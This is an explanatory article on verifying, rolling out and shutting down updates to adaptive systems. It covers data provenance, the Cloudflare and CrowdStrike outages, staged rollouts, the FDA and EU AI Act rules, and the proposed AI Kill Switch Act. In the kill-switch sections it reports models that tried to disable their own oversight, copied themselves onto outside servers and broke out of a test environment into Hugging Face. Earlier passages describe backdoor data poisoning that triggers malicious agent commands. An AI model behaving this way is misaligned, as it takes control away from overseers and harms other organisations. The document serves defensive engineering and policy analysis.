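This kind of policy works only if the training platform has not been compromised. An intruder who controls the whole platform, including its signing key, can issue a false statement with the expected digests. The platform should run each job in a fresh, isolated environment and keep the signing key outside that environment, so that an intruder who tampers with one job can't control the statement.

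### From VAMP to today's practice

The idea of protecting the whole chain is older than the current tools. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed a system called VAMP, adapted from one that traces the origin of photographs and videos. The maker of a dataset signs a manifest with digests of the data and labels. Whoever trains a model checks that manifest and similar ones for the software, then signs a manifest for the finished model that refers back to them. Users check the model before running it. Stokes and colleagues built this as a web service, with a public ledger to expose later changes to the manifests.

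At the time, people often copied training data between sites with at most a simple digest on a web page to check it against, so VAMP would have been a real improvement. It guards against someone altering a dataset after its maker has signed it, and against a model-builder using the wrong copy. But the claim in the title holds only for poisoning that happens after signing, because a dataset that was already poisoned when its maker signed it would pass every check. Stokes and colleagues also assumed that VAMP's own computers, software tools and certificate authorities were secure, so they did not set out to prevent an intrusion like the one at SolarWinds.

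Since then, signing has spread mostly to models rather than their training data, as in NVIDIA's catalogue. Maruseac and colleagues designed the OpenSSF format so that it can also be used to sign datasets, but in June 2025 its section on training data was still only planned. Sharif reported in March 2026 that common inventory formats list a model's origins but provide no cryptographic way to verify them. Buyers today can often check who published a model, but they will rarely receive a signed record of the data it learned from.

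### When the approved source is poisoned

Good provenance does stop some data attacks. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. An attacker can buy a lapsed address and put different pictures there, so later users train on images the dataset's makers never saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this method could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for roughly $60. If the makers had signed a digest of each picture along with its address, the replacements would not match.

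Wikipedia is a harder case, because a policy would probably approve it and anyone can edit it. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a training set keeps whatever the pages contained when its makers copied them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who timed the edits well could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. That 0.27% is nearly three times the share of poison in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. The attestation would correctly name Wikipedia as the source, with the right digest, and the policy would accept it.

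Developers can screen the text before signing, and Sharif's format has a field for the result. In the draft's example, that field records a statistical search for outliers that flagged no documents. A collection full of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents could get the same entry, because they read like ordinary technical writing and, if the trigger is a common file path, contain no odd strings. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger is.

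Provenance is more useful after someone discovers the poison. Suppose the fraud service's operators learn in May that one merchant has been reporting genuine frauds as honest payments since February. The data statements show which batches contain that merchant's reports, and the training statements show that the April model used them and January's did not. The operators can tell within minutes which model to distrust, although removing what it learned is a separate job. If they kept the data along with the digests, they can also search the exact training data with detection methods that didn't exist when they trained the model. They can trace a problem in the dispute agent's language model only as far back as the outside developer has signed and shared its records.

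## Checking an update before it takes effect

The fraud service's July model could pass every check of its signature and provenance and still crash the program that loads it, or give worse answers than the model it replaces. Operators can look for both problems after verifying the model and before activating it, starting with the checks that use the fewest resources.

1. Check the file's format and size.
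2. Load it into a copy of the real program and run ordinary inputs through it.
3. Compare its answers with the current version's answers on stored cases.
4. Hold it for a person to review if the answers have moved by more than a set amount.
5. Release it to a small group first and widen the group only if measurements stay good. This is a staged rollout.

### Format and size limits

A validation program can confirm in a fraction of a second that every rule in a file refers to a known field, that no amount is negative and that no rule appears twice. It should also compare the file with the previous one. If a file usually holds 900 rules and the next one holds 2,000, the new file may be correct, but somebody should look at it before it takes effect.

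The receiving program also needs a safe way to handle a file that breaks a limit. If a server refuses the file and keeps using the previous one, customers notice nothing. If its programmers assumed that no file would break the limit, the server may crash, as Cloudflare's servers did on 18 November 2025.

### Cloudflare's feature file

The program that read Cloudflare's feature file set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the bot model normally used about 60. Another program built the file by querying a database for the columns of a table. The query named the table but not its database, which caused no trouble while only one copy of the table was visible to the program's account. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions to make the underlying copies visible to accounts as well. The query then returned duplicates, and the file grew past 200 features. Cloudflare says the file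 doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features, and does not explain the rest of the increase.

The newest version of Cloudflare's traffic software checked the limit but had no instructions for handling a failed check, so it stopped. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. An older version, which some customers still used, kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites with rules against bots would have blocked many real visitors. A check only for crashes would have missed the older version's failure.

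The engineers were changing the database machines gradually. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a changed machine. Each file, good or bad, went to the whole network, so websites failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its own network, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had an earlier file in place worldwide by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

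No attacker was involved. Cloudflare's own systems had produced the file, so a signature would only have confirmed its origin. If the program that published the file had enforced the same limit of 200, it could have refused the file before any server received it.

### Channel File 291

A validation program relies on a description of what the receiving program accepts, and that description can be wrong. Such an error contributed to the failure of millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

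The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike sends the sensor new detection patterns in channel files, which it updates several times a day, according to its *Technical Details*. The files contain no program code and are separate from the sensor's machine-learning models, so they resemble the fraud service's rule files.

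In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of the new rule type for this detection listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, and every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the tests never made the sensor use the missing input.

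CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes what happened next. The new rule type passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released one rule that day and three more in April, and all four worked. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it released two more, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The validation program accepted this rule because the definition listed 21 inputs. When Windows next notified a customer's sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It found an invalid memory address, and Windows crashed.

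CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) states that staff first had to repair machines manually and that about 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July.

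CrowdStrike's chief executive said that the outage was not a cyberattack, so checks against tampering could not have prevented it. The company's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes how the sensor confirms that it is talking to a CrowdStrike server, compares each channel file with a SHA-256 digest, and repeats the comparison before loading the file from disk. It doesn't mention digital signatures, but the faulty file would have passed a signature check too.

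Running the new rule on an ordinary Windows machine would probably have exposed the fault. The test would have had to apply the rule to an event, because loading the file alone did not cause the crash. CrowdStrike had stress-tested a sample rule when it introduced the new type, then relied on the validation program for later rules. It has since begun testing every new rule and including tests that require a particular value in each field. It also changed the sensor to check the length of the list before reading from it, which protects customers even when the validation program and the tests both miss a mismatch.

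Microsoft's certification also does not cover channel files that CrowdStrike writes after testing, because the programme tests each new sensor version with the files current at that time.

### Higher accuracy and new mistakes

The July model could load without an error, get more payments right than April's model, and still decline honest customers whom April's model approved. Average accuracy counts how many answers are right, but not which ones. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. On one set of test cases,

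change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

A small gain in accuracy can hide many changes in both directions. Angioni and colleagues compared seven published models that classify small photographs. When one model replaced another, the error rate fell from 12.97% to 12.89%, but 4.09% of the answers went from right to wrong. This means 4.17% went from wrong to right, for a net gain of eight correct answers in every 10,000.

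Resistance to attack can change in the same way. The researchers searched for slight alterations to each picture that would make a model misclassify it. They succeeded on 44.15% of pictures with the old model and 40.65% with the new one, so the new model was more secure on average. But they could fool the new model on 5.40% of pictures for which they had found no such alteration against the old one.

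Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising a new model during training when it departs from the old model's correct answers. An earlier method of this kind cut the negative flips in this replacement from 4.09% to 1.88% but raised the share of newly vulnerable pictures from 5.40% to 14.40%. A developer who tracks only one measure could therefore make the other worse. Angioni and colleagues designed a method to limit both, which reduced them to 2.52% and 4.55%.

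These models differed in design and training, so a quarterly retraining of a single model might flip fewer answers. Angioni and colleagues expect similar results for malware and spam detection but did not test them.

A behavioural regression test looks for such flips by running both versions on the same stored cases and listing every answer that changes. Suppose the fraud service has 10,000 past payments with known outcomes. April's model judges 9,700 correctly and July's 9,750, with 200 positive flips and 150 negative ones. If 120 of the negative flips are honest payments at pharmacies, pharmacists will have good reason to complain, even though July's model is more accurate overall. The test should therefore count flips separately for each type of merchant. It should also include cases that must never flip, such as the €900 purchase on a stolen card.

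### Limits on how far behaviour may move

The operators might use the test to release a model automatically if at most 2% of all stored payments, and at most 3% for any type of merchant, are newly wrong. The July model meets the overall limit with 1.5%. If pharmacies account for 800 of the stored payments, their rate is 15%, so the release program holds the model for review. It shouldn't reject the model automatically, because the data scientists sometimes intend a large change.

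The service can test each hourly rule file by replaying the previous hour's payments through it. The 14:00 file that matched every card from a large bank would have declined about 4,000 more payments than the 13:00 file. The release program would have held it back under a limit of 500 extra declines. During a real wave of fraud, an analyst could review the replayed payments and approve a rule that exceeds the limit.

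Changes to the merchants' thresholds aren't issued as releases that can be held back, so their limits belong in the learning program. The program could keep every threshold between 0.70 and 0.90 and change it by at most 0.02 a day. Criminals who make small honest purchases to loosen a threshold of 0.80 would then need at least five days to raise it to 0.90 and could raise it no further.

Operators can compare each candidate with a fixed version that people have reviewed, as well as with the version before it. If they compare it only with the version before, they can miss the kind of slow drift that Nagaraj's running total detects.

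Stored payments can't include a kind of purchase that didn't exist when the service collected them, and they are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

### Staged rollout

Live use includes inputs that nobody thought to store for testing. A staged rollout applies the update to a small part of the system first, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

Both companies already released their programs in stages, but not the files they sent out more often to change what those programs did. CrowdStrike gave each new sensor to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Channel files skipped these stages. Cloudflare tried new software on employees' traffic, then on free customers' traffic and then on everyone else's, but its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that a configuration change reached 90% of its servers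 within seconds.

The size of the test group determines which faults it is likely to reveal. Suppose an update crashes a random 1% of machines. Each test machine then has a 0.99 chance of surviving, so with 300 of them

P(at least one crash) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Rarer faults need larger groups.

| Share of machines that crash | Test machines needed for a 95% chance of seeing a crash |
|---|---|
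| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of test machines needed to catch a faulty update is roughly three divided by the share of machines it crashes. Even if none of 300 test machines crashes, the true rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean about 85,000 crashes among 8.5 million machines.

Each machine also has to run long enough for ordinary events to occur. CrowdStrike now waits after each stage to collect measurements. A crashed machine may be unable to report the crash, so an operator should treat missing reports as a warning.

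A staged rollout would also have contained the fraud service's bad 14:00 rule. If the service first applies the rule to 1% of payments, it tests about 167 payments in ten minutes. It would normally decline fewer than one of these, but the bad rule declines about seven honest customers as well, which is enough to stop the rollout. The rule would turn away about 670 honest customers in the same ten minutes if the service applied it to all payments.

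Releasing a good rule in stages lets some fraud through. Suppose a new rule would catch six frauds an hour, and the service applies it to 1% of payments for ten minutes, to 10% for another ten, and then to all of them. About two frauds get through that an immediate release would have caught. For most rules, the protection against a bad update is worth that loss. When thieves are using a large batch of stolen cards, the analysts may reasonably shorten the stages.

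### Inputs the test group never meets

The calculation assumes that the test machines resemble the others. Suppose the July model crashes whenever it scores a payment in yen, and 1% of the service's servers handle yen. If the operators choose 300 test servers that handle only euros, none of them can crash:

P(at least one crash) = 1 − 1^300 = 0

Adding another 3,000 such servers would not reveal the fault, but one server that handles yen would reveal it with its first yen payment.

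CrowdStrike's earlier rules ran on customers' machines for more than four months, but this long test never included a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. The earlier rules' success was therefore no evidence that such a rule would work, although the company cited it among its reasons for releasing the July rules.

Google had the same problem in June 2025 even though it had used a staged rollout (incident report quoted in Willison, 2025). On 29 May, Google began releasing new code for Service Control, which checks whether requests to its cloud services comply with customers' quotas and policies. The code went out region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. On 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the untested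 code ran in every region. According to a copy of the report published by Ventrata, a Google customer, the code crashed because it couldn't handle the missing data.

Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the policy data that activated it. Testing a policy with blank fields in the first region would have triggered the crash while the damage was still limited to that region. Rolling out the policy change in stages would have limited the crash even if nobody had thought of that test.

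Operators can make a test group more representative by choosing machines from every region, software version and type of customer. They can also send these machines rare inputs, such as an empty field or a payment in an unusual currency. Starting with employees or free customers keeps early failures away from the most important users, but reveals little about features that only paying customers use.

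### Cloudflare's repair plan

Cloudflare published its repair plan on 19 December 2025, after another bad configuration change caused an outage earlier that month. It aimed to finish by the end of March 2026, and on 1 May it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete.

Cloudflare's main addition is an internal tool called Snapstone. It packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses the change if they deteriorate. Teams can use it for a data file, such as the feature file, or for a single setting. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do.

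The company also changed its servers to keep using the old file when they can't read a new one. If the old bot-management file is unavailable, servers let traffic through without it. For other products, engineers decided case by case whether to let traffic through or block it.

Cloudflare has also divided the system that runs customers' programs into separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates reach free customers first. The company started more than 50 of these releases in one week, some of them overlapping, which shows that staged updates can be frequent. It plans to extend this arrangement to many other systems.

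Engineers now have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. Mandatory coding rules ban the command that turned an oversized file into a crash, except in tests and build scripts. An AI reviewer checks new code against those rules.

Cloudflare says that its systems would now detect the November fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because the gradual release and the fallback to the old file protect against it separately. But this is the company's own assessment, and the announcement does not report a test with a similar faulty file. Cloudflare (2026) also describes an outage on 20 February, while the work was still under way, and explains that the plan included removing risky manual steps from the system that manages customers' internet addresses.

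Keeping the old file creates a smaller problem. A server that rejects every new file keeps using old rules, as it would under a freeze attack. It should alert an engineer after a few rejections, before its rules become badly out of date.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators who approve a particular version face the same difficulty as the fraud service's review panel. A manufacturer may leave a model unimproved for years if every retraining needs a new application, but if no retraining needs one, the model in use will soon differ from the one the regulator approved.

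The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says the FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the original marketing application. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) says a plan should contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

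The FDA issued its first final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. The current version, from August 2025, is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, an update that the plan covers needs no new marketing application, but some other changes still do.

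The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The new model would have to find at least 92% of strokes in a fixed test set and do no worse than the current model on any one scanner. The manufacturer could release a model that meets both conditions, but it could not use the plan to make the program detect tumours. Because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before training the new model, it can't later choose a test that favours that model.

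The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. These must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

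Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout its life, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate. If the system continues to learn, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. A fraud detector could create this kind of feedback loop by declining most payments from one neighbourhood, because its later training data would then include few honest payments from there to correct the bias.

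These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

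The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but under the AI Act, providers of most systems in the listed uses carry out their own conformity assessment, so the same company may write the plan and judge whether it is adequate. Medical devices that need an outside assessor under EU device law get a more independent check.

The fraud service would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Its review panel could still apply the method to the service's thresholds by approving the learning program, the permitted range and the daily limit once, instead of approving every change.

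## Choosing what a kill switch turns off

Checks before release miss some faults, such as a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the stored payments. Once a bad update is live, the operators have to decide how much of the system to stop. They need to stop enough to end the harm without needlessly cutting off a service that people depend on.

### Five actions

An operator can respond to a bad update in five ways, listed here from the mildest to the most forceful.

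| Action | What continues | Harm that remains | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new updates | The current version, with any adjustments it makes by itself | Everything the current version already does wrong | New releases, including corrections |
| Keep learning but do not apply the result | The current behaviour, held still | The same faults, but learning no longer adds to them | Adaptation to new conditions |
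| Return to the last-known-good state | An earlier version | Effects that have already spread, and the earlier version's own weaknesses | Everything added or learned since |
| Bypass the adaptive part and use a fallback | The rest of the system, with fixed behaviour in the gap | Faults in the parts still running | The accuracy that the adaptive part contributed |
| Shut down everything | Nothing | Damage already done, and damage from missing decisions | The whole service |

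Blocking new releases doesn't stop a system from adjusting itself. The fraud service would keep changing its merchants' thresholds. To freeze those too, the operators can have the learning program update a separate copy that the payment servers don't use. If the copy's thresholds still look sensible after a few days, the engineers can apply them.

A mild action can be the wrong one. If the current version is faulty, refusing updates keeps the fault in place and blocks the file that would correct it. Operators often need to combine actions, such as restoring one channel while freezing another.

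### Drawing the boundary

Each action also needs a scope, meaning the part of the system to which it applies.

| Scope | What the fraud service could stop | What it needs for this |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | All rule files | A setting on each server that skips the rules |
| Version | The rule file with one particular digest | That digest in every decision record |
| Feature | The model's count of a card's recent payments | A substitute value, tested with the model |
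| Customer | One merchant's threshold | A separately stored threshold for each merchant |
| Region | Automatic decisions in one country | Settings that can differ by country |
| Agent | The agent that investigates disputes | A login that no other program uses |

Switching off a feature is hard because the model still needs a number in its place. Suppose the program that counts recent payments breaks, and the operators replace its output with a fixed value of 1. For the €900 purchase on a stolen card, z falls from 3.7 to 4.5 + 0.8 − 4 = 1.3, and the fraud score falls from 0.98 to 0.79. That is just under the merchant's threshold of 0.80, so the service approves the payment. The operators would have to lower the thresholds at the same time, and they can only know by how much if somebody has tested the model with the fixed value.

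### What has to exist beforehand

Engineers have to build separate identities, separate state and a tested fallback while the system is still working, because nobody can create these boundaries during an emergency.

A separate identity for each part lets operators name the one they want to stop. Each decision record should list the digests of the model and the rule file, along with the threshold that applied. When customers complain about declined payments, staff can then see what the complaints have in common instead of guessing from records that contain only the word "declined".

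Firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union have had a duty of this kind since January 2018. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it connects to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. These duties let a firm withdraw one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the others in the market. Cancelling doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm that has bought shares and then cancels the matching sale still owns the shares and may lose money on them.

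Separate state means restoring one part doesn't overwrite another. If the fraud service saves all 5,000 thresholds as a single file, it can't restore one merchant's threshold to last week's value without also restoring the other 4,999. Agents that share a memory have a similar problem, because when one is stopped, the rest keep acting on notes it wrote.

The fallback needs its own tests under the full load it would carry. It must also not rely on the part it replaces. A fixed set of rules won't help during a database failure if it reads its list of stolen cards from the same database. The service could run the fallback on a sample of payments every day without acting on the results, so that engineers would know how many frauds the fallback misses before they had to rely on it.

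### Stopping the 14:00 rule file

The bad rule file from 14:00 declines 4,000 honest payments an hour. To compare responses, suppose that each approved fraud costs €200 and each wrongly declined payment costs €5 in lost fees and complaints. Suppose also that the 14:00 file contains some good new rules that catch six frauds an hour. The costs below are relative to normal service.

| Action | Cost per hour | Reason |
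|---|---|---|
| Refuse new rule files | €20,000 | The bad rule stays |
| Hold the thresholds still but keep learning | €20,000 | The bad rule stays |
| Return to the 13:00 file | €1,200 | Six more frauds get through |
| Bypass all rule files | €8,000 | 40 more frauds get through |
| Shut down and approve everything | €48,000 | 240 more frauds get through |
| Shut down and decline everything | About €490,000 | The service turns away 99,700 honest customers but stops the 60 frauds it usually misses |

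Returning to the 13:00 file would cost the least. Shutting down the whole service would cost more than leaving the bad rule in place, even if the shutdown used the cheaper option of approving everything.

Freezing the thresholds does nothing about the rule, but complaints about the declined payments have been loosening the thresholds. Although no threshold can have moved far with a daily limit of 0.02, the operators should freeze them until somebody has removed those complaints from the data.

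### A poisoned threshold

The remedy for a poisoned threshold is different, because there is no bad file to withdraw. Suppose criminals spend five days making small, legitimate purchases at an electronics shop until its threshold has risen from 0.80 to 0.90. They then start using stolen cards. A typical theft is a €700 purchase, the card's third payment within an hour, so z is 3.5 + 2.4 − 4 = 1.9 and the fraud score is 0.87. The payment now goes through, although the old threshold would have stopped it.

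Refusing new releases has no effect, and holding the threshold at 0.90 lets the thefts continue. But a mild action can be enough if it comes early. If the operators had noticed the drift on the second day and held the threshold at 0.84, the service would still be declining these purchases.

Restoring the threshold to 0.80 stops the thefts, but the learning program still has the misleading purchases in its data. If it resumes learning from them, it could raise the threshold to 0.88 in four days, and the thefts would succeed again. The operators also have to know when the attack began, because if they restore yesterday's value, it may already be 0.88.

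The simplest response is therefore to switch this one merchant to a fixed threshold of 0.80, which the learning program can't change. This works even if nobody knows the date of the attack. Decisions for that merchant will be somewhat less accurate for a while, but the other merchants won't be affected.

The criminals may have prepared more than one shop, so the operators can search for every merchant whose threshold rose by the full 0.02 on five consecutive days. Some of these will be honest shops that had a busy week, but a fixed threshold will cause them only a few declined payments, so the operators can include merchants they are unsure about.

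### Harm that passes outside the scope

The electronics shop's fixed threshold might not protect a florist in another city. Suppose the service's newest model also uses each card's record across all merchants, and subtracts 1.2 from z for a card with many approved purchases and no complaints. The criminals' small purchases have given their cards excellent records. When they make the same €700 purchase at the florist, z is 0.7 and the score is 0.67, so the service approves it. This happens even though nobody has changed the florist's threshold, because the model uses the same card records for both shops. The operators also need to remove the suspect purchases from those records or switch off the card-record feature.

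Harm can also spread when one model learns from another's answers. Suppose merchants keep a small model in their shops for times when the connection fails, and the service trains it every night to imitate the main system. By the time the operators withdraw the bad rule file at 14:45, it has declined 3,000 honest payments. The main system correctly declines about 5,760 payments a day, so about a third of the declines in that night's training data are wrong, all on cards from one bank. The next morning, the small model may treat that bank's customers as likely thieves, even though the operators withdrew the rule the previous afternoon.

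Provenance records make such paths traceable. The operators can follow them in three steps.

1. Put the digest of the bad version on a list.
2. Add everything whose records name an item on the list as an input, such as a decision log, a model or an agent's note.
3. Repeat step 2 until it finds nothing new.

Here the list would start with the rule file and grow to include the day's decisions, then the small model. After a few weeks it might cover almost the whole system, since most models learn from past decisions. The operators then have to judge how much each item depends on the bad version. The 3,000 wrongful declines are only about 0.1% of the day's 2.4 million payments, so they hardly affect a model that predicts traffic volume, but they greatly affect one that learns mainly from declines. The search also covers only the company's own records, so it won't find a partner that has trained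 a model on the service's answers without recording where they came from.

### Letting activity through or blocking it

A fallback has to give some answer, and the simplest are to approve everything or decline everything. Let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, L the loss from approving a fraud and c the loss from declining an honest customer. Approving everything is cheaper when

p × L < (1 − p) × c

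The service sees 300 frauds in 100,000 payments, so p is 0.003. Blocking everything would make sense only if an approved fraud cost at least 332 times as much as a wrongly declined payment. An approved fraud costs €200 and a wrongly declined payment costs €5, a ratio of 40, so the service should let payments through.

Blocking can be cheaper than approving for a narrower group of payments, such as those on a stolen batch of cards. If 60% of those payments are fraudulent, blocking them is cheaper whenever an approved fraud costs more than two-thirds as much as a wrongful decline. The fallback can therefore block cards on a fixed list and approve most other payments. For the few that are less clear-cut, it could ask the customer for a passcode or hold the order for a person to check.

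Average losses aren't enough to decide every case. When an action can't be undone, blocking it is usually safer even if harm is unlikely. A bank may recover money from a fraudulent payment, but it can't recall customer data that an agent has emailed to a stranger. But delay can also be dangerous, so a hospital that loses its AI tool for ranking urgent scans should have doctors read the scans in order of arrival rather than withhold them.

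Criminals may also try to trigger the fallback. Thieves have a reason to do so if it approves payments, and an extortionist could use it to shut down the business if it blocks payments. The operators should therefore watch for attacks while the fallback is running and run it no longer than necessary.

The systems that receive the fallback's answer have to interpret it correctly. In Cloudflare's November outage, customers' rules treated the older software's score of zero as a sign of a bot. A separate value meaning "no score available" would have let those customers choose how to respond.

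European law also recognises that stopping can be unsafe. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse a single output, where appropriate and proportionate. On the same condition, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". For the dispute agent, that might mean finishing or cancelling a refund it has already begun, so that the merchant's and customer's accounts still agree. The article doesn't define a safe state for each product, so the maker has to work that out. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not apply yet.

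### Whole-system or scoped shutdown

The strongest argument for shutting everything down is that operators may not know where the fault is. During Cloudflare's outage, a scoped switch would not have helped the engineers much until they knew which file to stop.

A capable agent might also cross the boundary its operators have drawn. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made a similar argument in support of a US bill on kill switches. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, quotes him as saying that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. If an agent can do that in live use, revoking its login may not be enough.

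Even a complete shutdown may be hard to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single off switch. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs on many of them. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

The case for scoped shutdown rests mainly on cost, and cost affects how soon anyone acts. Suppose q is the probability that an alarm is real, D is the damage per hour if nobody acts, and C is the hourly cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

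q × D > C

The bad rule file does €20,000 of damage an hour. Returning to the 13:00 file costs €1,200, so the operators should do it if they think there is more than a 6% chance that the new file is bad. Bypassing all rules costs €8,000, so that chance would have to be above 40%. Shutting down the whole service costs at least €48,000, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if they were certain the file was bad. An engineer whose only switch turns off everything would have to wait and look for another remedy.

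With a more dangerous fault, the same reasoning can favour a full stop. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the dispute agent is stealing card data, and the theft would do €10 million of damage in an hour. Stopping the agent costs almost nothing. Stopping everything costs €48,000 more, and it is worth that if the chance that the agent has already got into other parts of the system is e, where

0.10 × e × €10,000,000 > €48,000

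This gives e > 0.048, or about 5%. People who expect AI systems to cause very large harm and doubt that boundaries will hold therefore have good reason to want a full stop, while those thinking of faulty rule files have equally good reason to want a scoped one. A company can build both, and for a fault like the agent's it can shut everything down first, then reopen each part as engineers clear it. Deciding who may order the full stop is harder, and several members of the US Congress tried to settle that question in 2026.

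### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. Within days, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in response. A print of the bill dated 13 July would cover an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The fraud service would be far too small to meet these thresholds.

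The Department of Homeland Security would have to require such companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing answers
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

Suspending a single account or pattern of use is already a scoped switch. The bill also lists milder measures, including slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities (a feature switch), and moving whatever depends on it to a backup (a fallback) or an earlier version (restoration). The department would have to consider requiring these measures, and consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it would not have to require them. Lieu's office says the bill establishes a graduated response, which is a stronger claim than the wording of the print supports. No measure on either list deals specifically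 with updates or learning.

The department could also issue emergency orders, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would operate the switch, and that the government would have no direct access to its servers. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

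The department could issue an order only after determining that an incident had occurred. A credible risk of one would not be enough. Incidents include unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage, but also interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, so the department wouldn't have to wait for deaths or heavy losses.

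The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That could exclude the incident Lieu's office says the bill answers, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were under test. A government lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's systems is no longer a structured test. Congress could remove the doubt by saying so in the bill.

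It would also miss open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Ted Lieu said in an article on his office's website that the bill as written would not affect these models, and called them a difficult problem. A developer can stop serving its own copy but cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that companies may be unable to stop a dangerous system, because no law requires them to keep that ability. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to brakes and expects companies that have them to release products faster and win more customers. That is plausible for customers such as hospitals and banks. If the commercial benefit is as large as he suggests, though,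 many companies would build the controls without a law.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use these powers quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were more likely to misuse them or create unforeseen problems. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety, which would leave "a sort of false baseline of safety".

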